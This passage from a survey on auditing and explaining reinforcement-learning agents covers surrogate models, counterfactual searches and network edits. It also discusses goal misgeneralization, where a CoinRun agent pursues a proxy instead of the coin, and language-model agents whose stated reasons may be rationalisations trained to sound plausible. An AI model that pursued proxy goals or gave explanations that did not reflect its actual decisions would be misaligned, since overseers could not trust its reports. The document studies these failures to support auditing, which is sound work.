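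### Letting a language model question the simulator

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents AXIS, a system that answers questions about simulated traffic, such as why a car changed lanes. A language model both chooses the simulations and writes the explanation. In each of up to ten rounds, it can add or remove a vehicle, make one behave differently, or look up what one was doing. It then uses the results to revise its explanation.

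These simulations provide different kinds of evidence. In one scene, vehicle 0 moved left as vehicle 1 merged into its lane. When vehicle 0 was made to stay in the lane, it had to slow down, which shows the consequence of the foil. Stopping vehicle 1 from merging and letting vehicle 0 choose again tests whether the merge caused the move. According to one of the explanations, vehicle 0 then stayed in its lane, which supports the answer that it had moved because of vehicle 1.

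Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenes. Another model, Claude 3.5, rated each explanation from 1 to 5 by comparing it with one the researchers considered correct. Access to the simulator raised the average rating for all five models, for example from 3.59 to 4.23 for o4-mini. However, the researchers reported the best-rated explanation from several rounds of AXIS, which gave AXIS an advantage over a model that simply explained the scene. Claude also predicted a vehicle's next action from four options. Its accuracy rose with AXIS explanations from two of the models and fell with those from the other three, but most changes were small compared with the uncertainty.

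The language models also chose poorly what to simulate. Llama 3.3 70B would sometimes remove a vehicle it had not tested before and base its explanation only on that result. In the delivery robot example, a language model could simulate corridor A many times and find out only about spills. To discover why the robot took B, it would have to choose to move the strip.

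## Answers from a separate model of the agent

Some tools take their answers from a second, simpler model, called a surrogate, instead of running the policy itself in a simulator. A surrogate may imitate the environment, the policy, or a person talking about the policy. The answers can read much alike, so an auditor has to find out what the surrogate was built to imitate.

### A causal graph of StarCraft

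*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) answers "why?" and "why not?" questions about an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The agent has four actions, including building supply depots, which allow a larger army, and building barracks, which train soldiers. Nine variables describe the game, including the numbers of depots, barracks and army units.

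Their action influence model is a structural causal model, like the ones Miller used to define contrastive causes, but with an action attached to each arrow. For example, the number of army units depends on the numbers of depots and barracks only when the agent trains soldiers. Each variable therefore has a separate equation for each action that affects it. A person draws the arrows by hand. During training, the tool records each step's state, action, reward and next state, and fits the equations to these records by regression. A record of the agent building a depot updates only the equations for that action.

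To explain an action, the tool follows the arrows from the variable that the action changes to the rewards. More depots (S) allow more army units (Aₙ), which destroy more enemy units (D_u) and buildings (D_b):

S → Aₙ → D_u, D_b

Long chains would overwhelm people, so Madumal and colleagues define a minimally complete explanation, which keeps only the variable that the action changes directly, the variables just before the rewards, and the rewards. The depot chain is so short that it has no other variables to omit.

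In the main example, someone asks why the agent built a supply depot and not a barracks. The agent had 1 depot, 2 barracks and 22 army units. The tool estimates that the best conditions for choosing a barracks would be 3 depots, with everything else unchanged. It then applies the Difference Condition and keeps only the contrast between 1 depot and 3. A template turns this contrast into the answer that it is more desirable to build a supply depot, to have more depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

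This sentence leaves out the part that an auditor could test. If 3 depots are the right conditions for a barracks, the agent should build a barracks when it has 3 depots. The method never puts the agent in that situation to check whether it does. The number 3 comes from the causal model, which doesn't represent how the agent chooses.

Madumal and colleagues tested how well the model predicts the agent's next action. They ran every equation from the current state and picked the action whose equation predicted the biggest change. They reasoned that an agent trying to follow the best policy would take the action with the most impact. With linear regression, this method predicted 94.7% of actions in StarCraft but only 56.9% in BipedalWalker, where a simulated two-legged robot learns to walk. BipedalWalker's actions are continuous quantities, which the model can't handle accurately.

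In BipedalWalker, the model predicted the wrong action about 43% of the time. It could still produce a reason for the agent's actual action in those cases, but an auditor should ignore reasons for actions the model failed to predict. In StarCraft, this rule would exclude about one answer in 19.

The other 18 aren't necessarily faithful, because the prediction rule assumes that the agent plays well. Madumal and colleagues say they wanted models "faithful to the problem", which is not the same as faithful to the agent. A high score can also come from repetitive behaviour. If an agent takes one action 90% of the time, always predicting that action scores 90%.

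### The same answer for a different policy

Suppose someone draws a graph like this for the delivery robot, linking each corridor to its steps and spills. If an auditor asks "why not A?", the tool will answer that B is more desirable because it leads to fewer spills.

Like CrystalBox's forecasts, this answer would stay the same if the robot's policy detected water, because the graph describes the building. The policy affects the equations only by supplying the trips used to fit them, and any policy that tried both corridors often enough would produce much the same equations. Adding the blue strip to the graph wouldn't help, because paint causes neither steps nor spills, so a correct graph of the building has no arrow from the strip to either.

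The template also assumes that the agent chose well. If the strip ran along A and the robot walked into the water, the answer would probably be that A is more desirable because it takes fewer steps.

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which builds on the action influence model, concedes that that model's equations represent the environment, not the policy, so they can show that an action makes sense but not what led the agent to take it.

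### Decision trees that copy the policy

The distal-explanation method therefore fits a decision tree to the agent's recorded choices. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the agent has more than 2 barracks, that ends in an action. Unlike the equations, the tree would change if a different policy made different choices. To keep it readable, the researchers allowed only as many end points as the agent has actions. It predicted the agent's next action better than the equations in all six environments:

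| Environment | Causal equations (linear regression) | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |
| Cart Pole | 83.8% | 96.8% |
| Mountain Car | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Lunar Lander | 68.4% | 72.8% |
| Taxi | 68.2% | 82.4% |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9% | 68.0% |

The tree's tests are better evidence about the policy than the equations, but the tool doesn't report all of them. It removes any variable that is irrelevant to the action in the hand-drawn graph. In one example, the tree chose a supply depot because the agent had 4 army units and 1 barracks. The graph has no link from building depots to the number of barracks, so the final answer includes only the army units. The same filter would be a serious problem in the robot's case. Even if the tree correctly tested for the blue strip, the filter would remove the strip from the answer, because paint has no effect on spills.

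For a "why not?" question, the tool changes the values in the tree's tests just enough to make the tree choose the foil. In one case, the agent had 3 barracks and built a depot, and the tree would have switched to building a barracks at 1.99. Barracks come in whole numbers, so the answer implies that the agent would build another if it had 2. An auditor could check that on the agent itself.

A "distal" action is a later one that the current action makes possible. Thirty people wrote 240 explanations of agents' behaviour for the researchers and often mentioned what the agent would do next. The researchers therefore trained a small network to predict the later action, and its predictions are used in answers such as "train marines to enable an attack". The game's rules guarantee that some actions enable others. For example, a player can't train marines without a barracks. But this doesn't show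 that the agent built the barracks to train marines.

In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) deliberately overfitted larger trees to all the states in an environment, and the trees matched the policy's choices at least 99% of the time. When a user asks "why not?", their tool finds the most similar state in which the agent would choose the foil and shows the tree's rules for both states. In one demonstration, a robot can carry two boxes but fetches them one at a time. The rules show that it picks up a box only when it is carrying nothing. Someone who knew only the robot's capacity would have guessed wrong, so the answer reveals something about the policy.

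The range of states matters more than the tree's 99% score. If the blue strip runs along the wet corridor in some states, a tree has to test for the strip to copy every choice correctly. But if only 1% of the states are like that, a tree that tests for water could get all of them wrong and still score 99%.

### Teams of robots and logical rules

In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) extended "why not?" questions to teams. In their running example, one flying robot and two ground robots rescue a victim, put out a fire and clear an obstacle. Users choose yes-or-no features, such as whether a robot detects the obstacle. Their tool then samples the trained team's behaviour and counts the actions the robots take under each combination of features.

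If a user asks why two robots don't remove the obstacle, the tool collects the states in which they do remove it. It then looks for the simplest logical formula that is true in the state the user asked about and false in the collected states. A typical answer is that neither robot detects the obstacle.

When the search included every feature, it failed to finish within an hour for some larger teams. The answers also contained conditions that Boggess and colleagues considered redundant. For example, one answer was that the flying robot rescues the victim when it detects the victim and a ground robot does not detect the fire. They added a filter based on what each task requires. A rescue needs a flying robot and a ground robot, so the filter keeps features about the victim and drops those about the fire. With the filter, answers took less than four seconds even for teams of 19 robots. In a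 study with 116 people, participants answered on average 5.2 out of 6 questions correctly with filtered explanations and 2.3 with unfiltered ones.

However, a fire that is irrelevant to the task may still affect what the policy does. The extra condition could be an accident of the sample, or the robots could have learned to behave differently near a fire. The filter removes the condition in both cases, although an auditor would want to know about the second.

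Readable rules can also match little of an agent's behaviour. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) used a program that searches for the shortest set of logical rules to fit an agent's recorded choices. In a simulated warehouse where two robots deliver shelves, one rule was to move forward if the robot is carrying nothing and a wanted shelf is at most one cell to the north. This is sensible, but by the end of training the rules matched the robots' actions only about 30% of the time. The match was generally worse in larger warehouses, although the rules for loading a shelf still matched well.

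Even that figure overstates how well the rules match the robot's behaviour. Veronese and colleagues checked whether the rules implied each action the robot took, but they didn't count the times when the rules implied an action it didn't take. A rule to always move forward would therefore score 100% for moving forward.

The rules can contain only features that a person has defined. In a driving task, the agent received the positions, velocities and headings of nearby cars, but the researchers built their features from positions alone. If the agent had braked because another car was moving fast, no rule could have included that reason.

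### Explanations learned from human players

Some systems learn to explain an agent from people who have done the same task. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, trained a translation network to explain an agent's moves "as if a human had performed the behavior". The agent played Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), a later account of the project, reports that the training sentences were synthetic, generated by a grammar based on players' comments.

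In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) collected explanations in the players' own words. After each move, the game paused for 10 seconds while the player explained the move aloud. Software transcribed the explanation, and the player could correct the transcript. The researchers then used these explanations to train a network to turn a description of the board and the latest move into a sentence.

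They built two versions. One received only the 7 × 7 squares around the frog, because a learning agent could play well with a limited view like this. The other received the whole board. For the same move to the right, the first version's explanation was that there were cars to the left and in front, while the second's was that the frog wanted to be more central, with more time to react to cars from either side. If the agent has only the limited view, the whole-board version's explanations can rely on information the agent never received.

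Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that their rationales "do not necessarily reveal the true decision making process", and recommend adding other techniques when people need a deeper explanation. They avoided the word "rationalisation" partly because it can suggest making excuses, but the word still applies to a plausible reason that did not cause the choice.

These explanations depend only on the agent's moves and their effects on the game, so another agent that made the same move in the same situation would get the same explanation. If people walked the robot's two corridors while thinking aloud, many would mention the wet floor, and a network trained on their comments would output that as the robot's reason. Participants in the user studies judged qualities such as how humanlike and understandable the rationales were, and whether they justified the action. They could do this without knowing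 why the frog moved.

A language model can narrate another agent's moves without special training on players' comments, because it has learned from a huge amount of human explanation. Given just a log of states and actions, it can only suggest plausible causes of the behaviour. AXIS and TalkToAgent also let the language model run simulations, though AXIS's explanations had mixed success in helping another model predict a vehicle's next action.

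A more capable narrator would not solve the basic problem. Suppose one robot avoids water, another follows blue strips, and both take the dry corridor on every recorded trip. Their logs would be identical, so no language model could tell from them which robot it was describing. To tell the robots apart, the model would need records of trips on which they behaved differently.

### Programs that can look up their reasons

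Some programs don't need a surrogate because people can already read the structure that chooses their actions. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, for example, store explicit goals, beliefs and plans. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes an agent that wants coffee. It can go to the kitchen if it has a staff card, to Ann's office if she is in, or to a shop if it has money. These options are branches of a tree, and the program chooses between them by checking their conditions.

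Suppose someone asks why the agent fetched its own staff card. The full answer has six parts, including the goal of getting coffee from the kitchen, the fact that Ann is out and a preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee. If they ask why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the answer needs only two parts, that it had a card of its own and that it preferred to use that one. The method finds where the fact and the foil separate in the tree and leaves out the reasons they share.

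Winikoff tested this on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once the full explanations had more than 10 parts, the typical contrastive explanation stopped getting longer. In a study with 104 people, contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones, but neither led to significantly more trust than no explanation.

An answer about Ann being out can be faithful because the program checked whether she was in before it acted. Answers about preferences are less certain because, when several options were available, the method infers that the agent preferred the one it took. That would be wrong if the program had picked at random. Designers can make the inferred preferences more precise by storing the agent's values in the tree.

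The delivery robot's network has no such tree. Someone could draw one afterwards, with a goal of avoiding spills and a belief that A is wet, but that tree would be another surrogate.

### When a surrogate is good enough

Approximate models can still be useful. Examples are the "model of self" that Miller proposes and the folk psychology that people use to predict each other.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which is about language models that explain themselves, proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how a model will behave on related inputs. It compares this with popular methods such as LIME, which fit a simple model to a complex one's behaviour around a particular input. By this standard, a surrogate that predicts well is a good explanation even if it works quite differently inside from the model it explains. The action influence model has some support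 by the same standard, since its explanations helped people predict the StarCraft agent's next action in a study with 120 participants.

The weakness of this defence is that the result depends on which inputs the observer has to predict. Suppose an auditor has records of 200 trips on which the strip marked the dry corridor, and stages 10 more with the strip in the wet one. A surrogate that tests for water gets the first 200 right and the last 10 wrong. It scores 95.2% overall, slightly better than the causal equations did in StarCraft, while a surrogate that tests for the strip scores 100%. On the 10 staged trips alone, the water surrogate scores 0% and the strip surrogate still scores 100%.

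To stage those trips, the auditor first has to think of moving the strip. A decision tree can help, because each of its tests gives the auditor an input to try changing on the real robot. But the strip won't appear in the tree if the person who chose the features left it out.

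## Changing the situation or the network until the alternative is chosen

An auditor who wants to know why the robot took corridor B can change the situation or the network and let the robot choose again. If it now takes A, the auditor learns that it would have taken A if the thing changed had been different. This answer comes from the policy itself, so it doesn't rely on a surrogate imitating the policy well. It is still limited by which changes the auditor thinks of and whether each one alters only one thing.

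### Moving the strip and moving the water

Suppose again that the robot compares estimates for the two corridors, and that its spill estimate depends only on the blue strip. The auditor can move the strip, the water or both. The last column shows what a robot that really avoided water would do.

| Strip | Water | Robot's estimates | True values | Robot takes | Water-avoider takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
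| B | A (today) | A 2, B 3 | A 2, B 3 | B | B |
| A | A | A 6, B −1 | A 2, B 3 | A | B |
| B | B | A 2, B 3 | A 6, B −1 | B | A |
| A | B | A 6, B −1 | A 6, B −1 | A | A |

When only the strip moves, the robot follows it into the water. When only the water moves, the robot stays with B, which is now worth −1, and passes up 6. The auditor needs both tests because the first shows that the strip matters, but not whether the robot responds to the strip and the water together. The second shows that moving the water doesn't change this choice, though the robot might still react to water in a building with no strip.

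The auditor cannot learn which one mattered by moving both at once, because both robots switch to A. Yet only the first and last rows occurred in training, where the strip always marked the dry corridor. To separate the two explanations, the auditor has to create a situation that the robot never encountered.

### Searching the neighbouring states

Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, automate the search for changes that alter an action. Their method describes each state by a list of factors, some numerical (such as a position) and some categorical (such as a colour). The distance between two states is

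d(s, s′) = Σ |x_j − x′_j| + Σ 1[x_j ≠ x′_j]

The first sum covers the numerical factors. The second adds 1 for every categorical factor that differs. States one unit apart are neighbours.

The search starts from the actual state and checks which action the policy takes in each neighbouring state. If the action is the same, the state joins the "robustness region" and the search continues to its neighbours. If the action differs, the state is a counterfactual state and the search goes no further in that direction. The search covers nearer states before more distant ones, so the first counterfactual states it finds are the smallest changes that alter the action. Because it uses the policy itself and not a surrogate, its results are exact for every state it visits, provided the policy is deterministic.

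Elashkin and Grumberg tried this on a taxi that collects a passenger from one of four landmarks on a 5 × 5 grid, comparing three stages of a DQN's training. In one state, the taxi was already at the passenger's landmark. The untrained policy drove north into a wall, and did the same in a region of nine seemingly unrelated states. The half-trained and fully trained policies both picked up the passenger, with a region of just three states that differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi by one cell, or the passenger to another landmark, made the taxi drive instead. This answers "why pick up rather than drive?" well, and an auditor can check it directly.

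In another state, the taxi had to drive south to reach the passenger. The half-trained policy wrongly went north, and its region contained one state. The trained policy went south, and its region contained 125. A good policy's region can therefore be small or large, depending on whether the action is right only in special circumstances or in many.

In a second environment, an agent's decision to move forward held across only two states, which Elashkin and Grumberg interpret as a lack of confidence. But the search records only which action the network chooses, so the network could be almost certain of its choice in both states.

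The results also depend on how the size of a change is measured. Moving the passenger across the whole grid counts as one unit, the same as moving the taxi by one cell. About a fifth of the 500 taxi states can't occur in the game, and the policy's actions in those states may be arbitrary. The method also accepts any change of action, so an auditor with a particular foil in mind may have to search further.

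For the robot, the factors could be the strip's corridor and the water's corridor. The robustness region would then contain today's state and the state with only the water moved, and the smallest change would be to move the strip. But Elashkin and Grumberg let the user choose the factors, and a user might list only "which corridor is dry" and have the simulator repaint the strip to match. The smallest change would then be "A is dry and B is wet", and the auditor would wrongly blame the water even though every query to the policy was accurate.

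Several changes can be equally small, as in the taxi's case, and each is then a correct answer. But if either of two inputs is enough on its own, hiding just one may not change the decision. The second of Beechey and colleagues' self-driving cars, for example, needed only the direction or the distance on the road sign, so an auditor who hid them one at a time could conclude that neither mattered.

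### Generating a picture of the alternative

Many agents take images as input, and altering individual pixels rarely produces a recognisable scene. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, trained networks to redraw a frame of an Atari game, changing as little as possible, so that the agent would choose the alternative action. In one example from Space Invaders, the agent moves left and shoots in the original frame, but moves right in the redrawn frame, where one enemy is missing.

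An encoder compresses the frame into a code. A second network learns to predict the agent's action probabilities from this code, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. The code therefore keeps the general scene but loses the details that determine the action. A generator learns to rebuild the frame from the code and the action probabilities. To produce a counterfactual state, the tool shifts a representation of the agent's internal activity towards the foil, and the generator produces a matching frame.

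This method needs access to the agent's network, but *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) presents one that doesn't. The new method sorts frames by the action the agent takes in them and learns to translate a frame from one group to another. It changed the agent's decision more reliably than the earlier method while altering less of the image, though some of its pictures contained artefacts.

Even a perfectly realistic picture may hide the cause. Such a generator learns what the world looks like from the agent's own experience, where almost every picture of the robot entering A would show a dry floor with a blue strip. If asked for a picture in which the robot takes A, the generator would probably dry the floor and paint the strip. The robot would take A in that building, but the auditor couldn't tell which change caused the choice, because both were made at once, as in the last row of the table. A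 picture of a strip running through a puddle would look less realistic but be more informative, because only the strip would have changed.

A person can choose the changes instead. Saulières describes an interface by Druce and colleagues that shows how an agent would act after several prepared changes to a state, such as moving the player.

### Changes the agent could reach

Two states can look alike and yet be many steps apart, or the agent may have no way of getting from one to the other. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, therefore search for a sequence of actions A that leads from the current state x to a state where the policy would choose the foil a′. They give each sequence a score, with lower scores being better:

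L(x, A, a′) = αR + βF + γS

R is the number of actions. F is 1 minus the probability that the policy would take those actions, calculated from its Q-values. S is the share of simulated runs in which the sequence does not end in a state where the policy chooses the foil. The weights α, β and γ set the importance of each part.

F, which Gajcin and Dusparic call "fidelity", measures how typical the route is of the agent, not whether the answer names a cause. In their example, an agent can unlock a door with a red or a blue key. It may be true that the agent would have gone to the door if it had already collected the red key, but this answer misrepresents how the agent behaves if it always prefers the blue key.

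In two small grid worlds, every state that RACCER returned led the policy to choose the foil, compared with 58% and 46% of those returned by GANterfactual-RL, a method designed for images. But RACCER found no answer to 123 of 500 questions in one world, and in 80 of these the foil was an action that a well-trained agent would never take. In the other world, it found no answer to 77 of 400 questions, and 72 of these had such a foil.

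Reachability helps someone who wants to know how to get a different decision in future, but it can rule out the most important test for an auditor. No sequence of the delivery robot's actions can move the painted strip on the floor, so RACCER could never generate the change that exposes the cause.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares four methods on a more realistic task, in which an actor-critic policy moves bicycles between five stations of a simulated hire scheme, using 38 features such as the weather and the number of bicycles at each station. Two of the methods are newer versions of RACCER. "Advance" looks for future actions that would lead to a different decision, and "Rewind" looks for past actions that would have done so.

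| Method | Plausible answers | Features changed | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 82% | 69% | 0.7 milliseconds |
| RACCER | 100% | 31% | 191 seconds |
| RACCER-Advance | 100% | 57% | 35 seconds |
| RACCER-Rewind | 100% | 59% | 71 seconds |

GANterfactual-RL was fast only after about 16 hours of training. The study counted an answer as plausible if it obeyed three simple rules, such as that no station holds more bicycles than it has room for. Even the original RACCER changed about 12 of the 38 features on average, so an auditor wouldn't know which of the 12 had altered the decision. The study also counted any change of action as a success, including moving seven bicycles instead of six, although few people would ask about that difference.

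### An agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a real counterpart to the blue strip. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and still made its way competently to the end of the level. It had learned a proxy, a goal that coincided with the rewarded one throughout training.

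An agent could also miss the coin because the altered levels confuse it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks for this in similar experiments by scoring its agents on both the proxy goal and the true one. Agents that did badly on the true goal still did well on the proxy, which suggests they had kept their skills. The number of coins collected is a poor guide by itself, because a coin often lies in the agent's path. In *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, barely more than a baseline agent's 55.50%.

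Moving the coin refutes "it is going for the coin", but leaves at least two other answers. The agent might be running to the right or to the wall. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time, so "it runs to the right" is the better answer.

The critic, however, gave the highest value to positions just in front of the wall, where the coin used to be. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. An auditor who inferred the agent's goal from these estimates would have concluded that the agent was heading for the wall. This disagreement between actor and critic was measured, not stipulated as in the corridor example.

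It is less clear whether such agents detect the coin at all. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports signs that its CoinRun agent's internal state didn't represent the coin. But Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin a little less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have.

Changing the training levels, by contrast, helps explain how the habit arose. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to go after coins anywhere. These results support the explanation that the agent ran right because training had given it little reason to distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

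Langosco and colleagues also separated an object's colour from its shape. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had mostly learned to follow the colour.

### Checking what an importance map suggests

Importance maps, also called saliency maps, can suggest what to change, but researchers have often treated them as explanations. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used these maps. Forty of the claims explained the agent's behaviour, but only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence.

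Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses with versions of Atari games whose underlying state they could edit. The first was based on the common claim that Breakout agents learn to open a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. The map highlighted a tunnel, but when the researchers shifted all the bricks sideways, the highlighting weakened for shifts in one direction and strengthened for shifts in the other, so it depended on where the tunnel was.

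The other two hypotheses came from Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The map highlighted the displayed score about as strongly as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, randomised it or kept resetting it to zero. These changes hurt the agent's performance to different degrees, but the maps stayed much the same. Enemies also seemed to be highlighted more strongly when they were close to the player. Over 1,000 frames, however, highlighting had no substantial relationship with distance, and moving the enemies closer barely changed it.

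Atrey and colleagues conclude that these maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but not for explaining behaviour. The score experiment is their strongest evidence, because it measured the agent's performance as well as the map. The Breakout experiment measured only the map. It shows that the highlighting is poor evidence that the agent aims at tunnels, but it doesn't rule out that the agent does aim at them.

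They also warn about two kinds of faulty intervention. Blurring part of the screen, as many methods for making importance maps do, creates an image the game could never produce, and the network's response may mean little. A "fat-hand" intervention changes something relevant besides its target. If an auditor moved the robot's strip by laying a blue carpet that also soaked up the water, the robot's new choice would have two possible causes.

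### Editing a goal inside the network

An auditor can also change the network's internal activity rather than the scene. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, did this with a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares of the maze. When it was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

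In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separated, a simple model using three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close by, so "it follows the cheese" is a better answer in some mazes than in others.

The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues found 11 that seemed to mark the position of the cheese. To test this, they replaced the numbers in those channels with numbers from a different maze. If the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, the most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 cases. If it was in the same place, the action still changed in 11%, so the channels also carried other information that affected the choice.

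They then set just one of the 32,768 numbers in that layer to +5.5, at a position they chose. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the matching part of the maze, though this didn't work everywhere. On a measure of how readily the mouse took the direct path to a chosen square, editing one channel scored 0.647 on average and editing all 11 scored 0.695. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either, which suggests that other parts of the network track the cheese too.

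Bush and colleagues, who found plans inside an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, edited those plans in a similar way. For each square of the board, the network represents whether the agent will step there and from which direction, and whether it will push a box off the square and which way. The researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and, on the first square of the long route, a pattern pointing along that route.

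The researchers tested 200 levels with two routes for the agent to walk and 200 with two routes for pushing a box to a target. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent walked the longer route in 90.1% to 98.8% of cases and pushed the box along the longer route in 56.2% to 80.6%. Random patterns of similar strength succeeded in at most 33.7% of cases. The edits also changed the plan the researchers could read from the network, so they probably worked by altering the plan rather than simply disrupting the agent.

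The detour was a worse route, but "its plan went that way" would still be a correct explanation of it.

An edit can redirect an agent even if the auditor has misunderstood what the edited numbers represent. Suppose the robot's network contains a number that is high for corridor B, and someone has labelled it "dry". Raising that number for corridor A might send the robot into A whether the number represents a dry floor or blue paint. To find out which it represents, the auditor could copy the number from a building where the blue strip runs along the wet corridor, as Mini and colleagues did with their channels.

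### From one action to a strategy

Finding the cause of one action may not reveal the strategy it belongs to. The CoinRun agent makes many jumps in a level, and removing an obstacle may be the smallest change that would prevent one of them. An auditor could collect hundreds of correct answers like this without learning that the agent is ignoring the coin. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that their pictures don't show the long-term effects of following a policy.

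Another approach is to change the policy itself. Rachum and colleagues describe COUNTERPOL, a method by Deshmukh and colleagues that looks for the smallest change to a policy that would give it a chosen level of performance. They suggest adapting it to specific behaviours. For a driving agent that crashes too often, the smallest change might be to slow down instead of speeding up when another car is close ahead. The search can find different, equally small changes depending on where it starts. Its results also show how a better policy would behave, which may not explain why the current one behaves as it does.

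Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, summarise the causes of success and failure over a whole run. They add a small random shift to every action the policy takes and record the total reward, Y. They then learn a single number, Z, calculated from the states and actions, and a simple model in which Z causes Y. This model is meant to respond to shifts in the actions in the same way as the full system. Z is a sum of separate contributions from each variable at each moment, so people can see which contributions matter. They prove that for a certain class of systems, if an exact summary exists, it is unique apart from its scale and zero point.

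They applied the method to policies that swing a pendulum upright. One policy did better when it swung the pendulum clockwise than anticlockwise, although the task is symmetrical. Another let the pendulum tip over at the top and then had to swing it round again. The summary correctly indicated that pushing harder in one direction near the end would help. For a simulated robot arm that plays table tennis, the summary linked low rewards to swinging forward too early and to balls that bounced near the net or travelled towards the outer edge of the table. The positions of 400 missed balls were consistent with this.

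The shifts alter the policy's actions rather than its observations, so the summary can't show what the policy was responding to. Randomly nudging the robot into corridor A would reveal the risk of spills there, but not that it relies on the strip.

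## Asking a policy that can answer in words

Some policies can answer "why not?" questions asked in plain English. A language-model agent generates text, some of which triggers actions such as searching the web or editing a file. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot or a car. Some VLAs also write out their reasoning first. Developers train many systems of both kinds partly by reinforcement learning.

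Suppose a language model now drives the delivery robot and answers questions about its choices. Someone asks why it didn't take corridor A, and it replies, "Because A is wet." The reply sounds authoritative because it comes from the system that made the choice, but it could still be a rationalisation.

### Why fluency is no evidence

A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, picking each one based on the text so far. When someone asks it to explain a choice, it generates the explanation the same way, so the explanation need not describe the computation that produced the choice.

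Training also affects which reasons the model gives. In the human writing the model learned from, people avoid a corridor because it is wet, and hardly ever because of the paint. Developers then usually reward the model for answers that people or other models rate highly, and raters who can't see inside the network can only judge whether a reason sounds right. Both kinds of training make "because A is wet" a likely reply, even from a robot that follows the strip. People may do something similar, if Nisbett and Wilson are right that we use shared theories to explain our own choices.

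A model can also state the relevant fact correctly and then act against it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) analyses 200 runs in which gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, moved around a grid. In three of the failures it describes, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose that direction. Three cases are too few to show how common this is, but they show that an action need not depend on a fact the model has just written down.

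### Supplying the missing fact

A stated reason for rejecting an option is easier to test than most explanations, because it often names something the option lacks. If that was the real reason, supplying the missing thing should make the option more attractive. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) reports a test of this kind. Language models read a question and short profiles of several candidates, chose one, and then said which candidate they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. Rastogi added a sentence stating the missing fact to that profile and asked the question again in a fresh conversation.

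For one question, Llama-3.1-8B had to choose which of two films had the director who died later. It chose *Nootrukku Nooru* and said it ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because that film's profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi took a sentence about a director who died in 2010 from another film's profile, rewrote it to be about *The Hole in the Wall*, and added it to that film's profile. The model then switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new information. The inserted fact was false, but the model's stated reason was only that the profile omitted this information.

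The model might switch its choice just because any extra text disturbs it. As controls, Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length to the same profile, and, in separate trials, added the relevant and irrelevant sentences to the profile of a third candidate that the model hadn't mentioned. In the film example, only the relevant sentence in the rejected film's profile changed the choice. Rastogi also repeated every question with nothing edited, and all 1,264 choices stayed the same.

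The main run had three parts. Part A used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and four candidates per question, Part B used three other models, and Part C used the first three again but with six candidates. In the table, the first number is how many questions had the model choosing the edited candidate only with the first version, and the second is how many had it doing so only with the second version. The odds ratio, in brackets, comes from dividing one count by the other. A dagger marks results that stayed significant after correcting for twelve comparisons.

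| Comparison | Part A | Part B | Part C |
|---|---|---|---|
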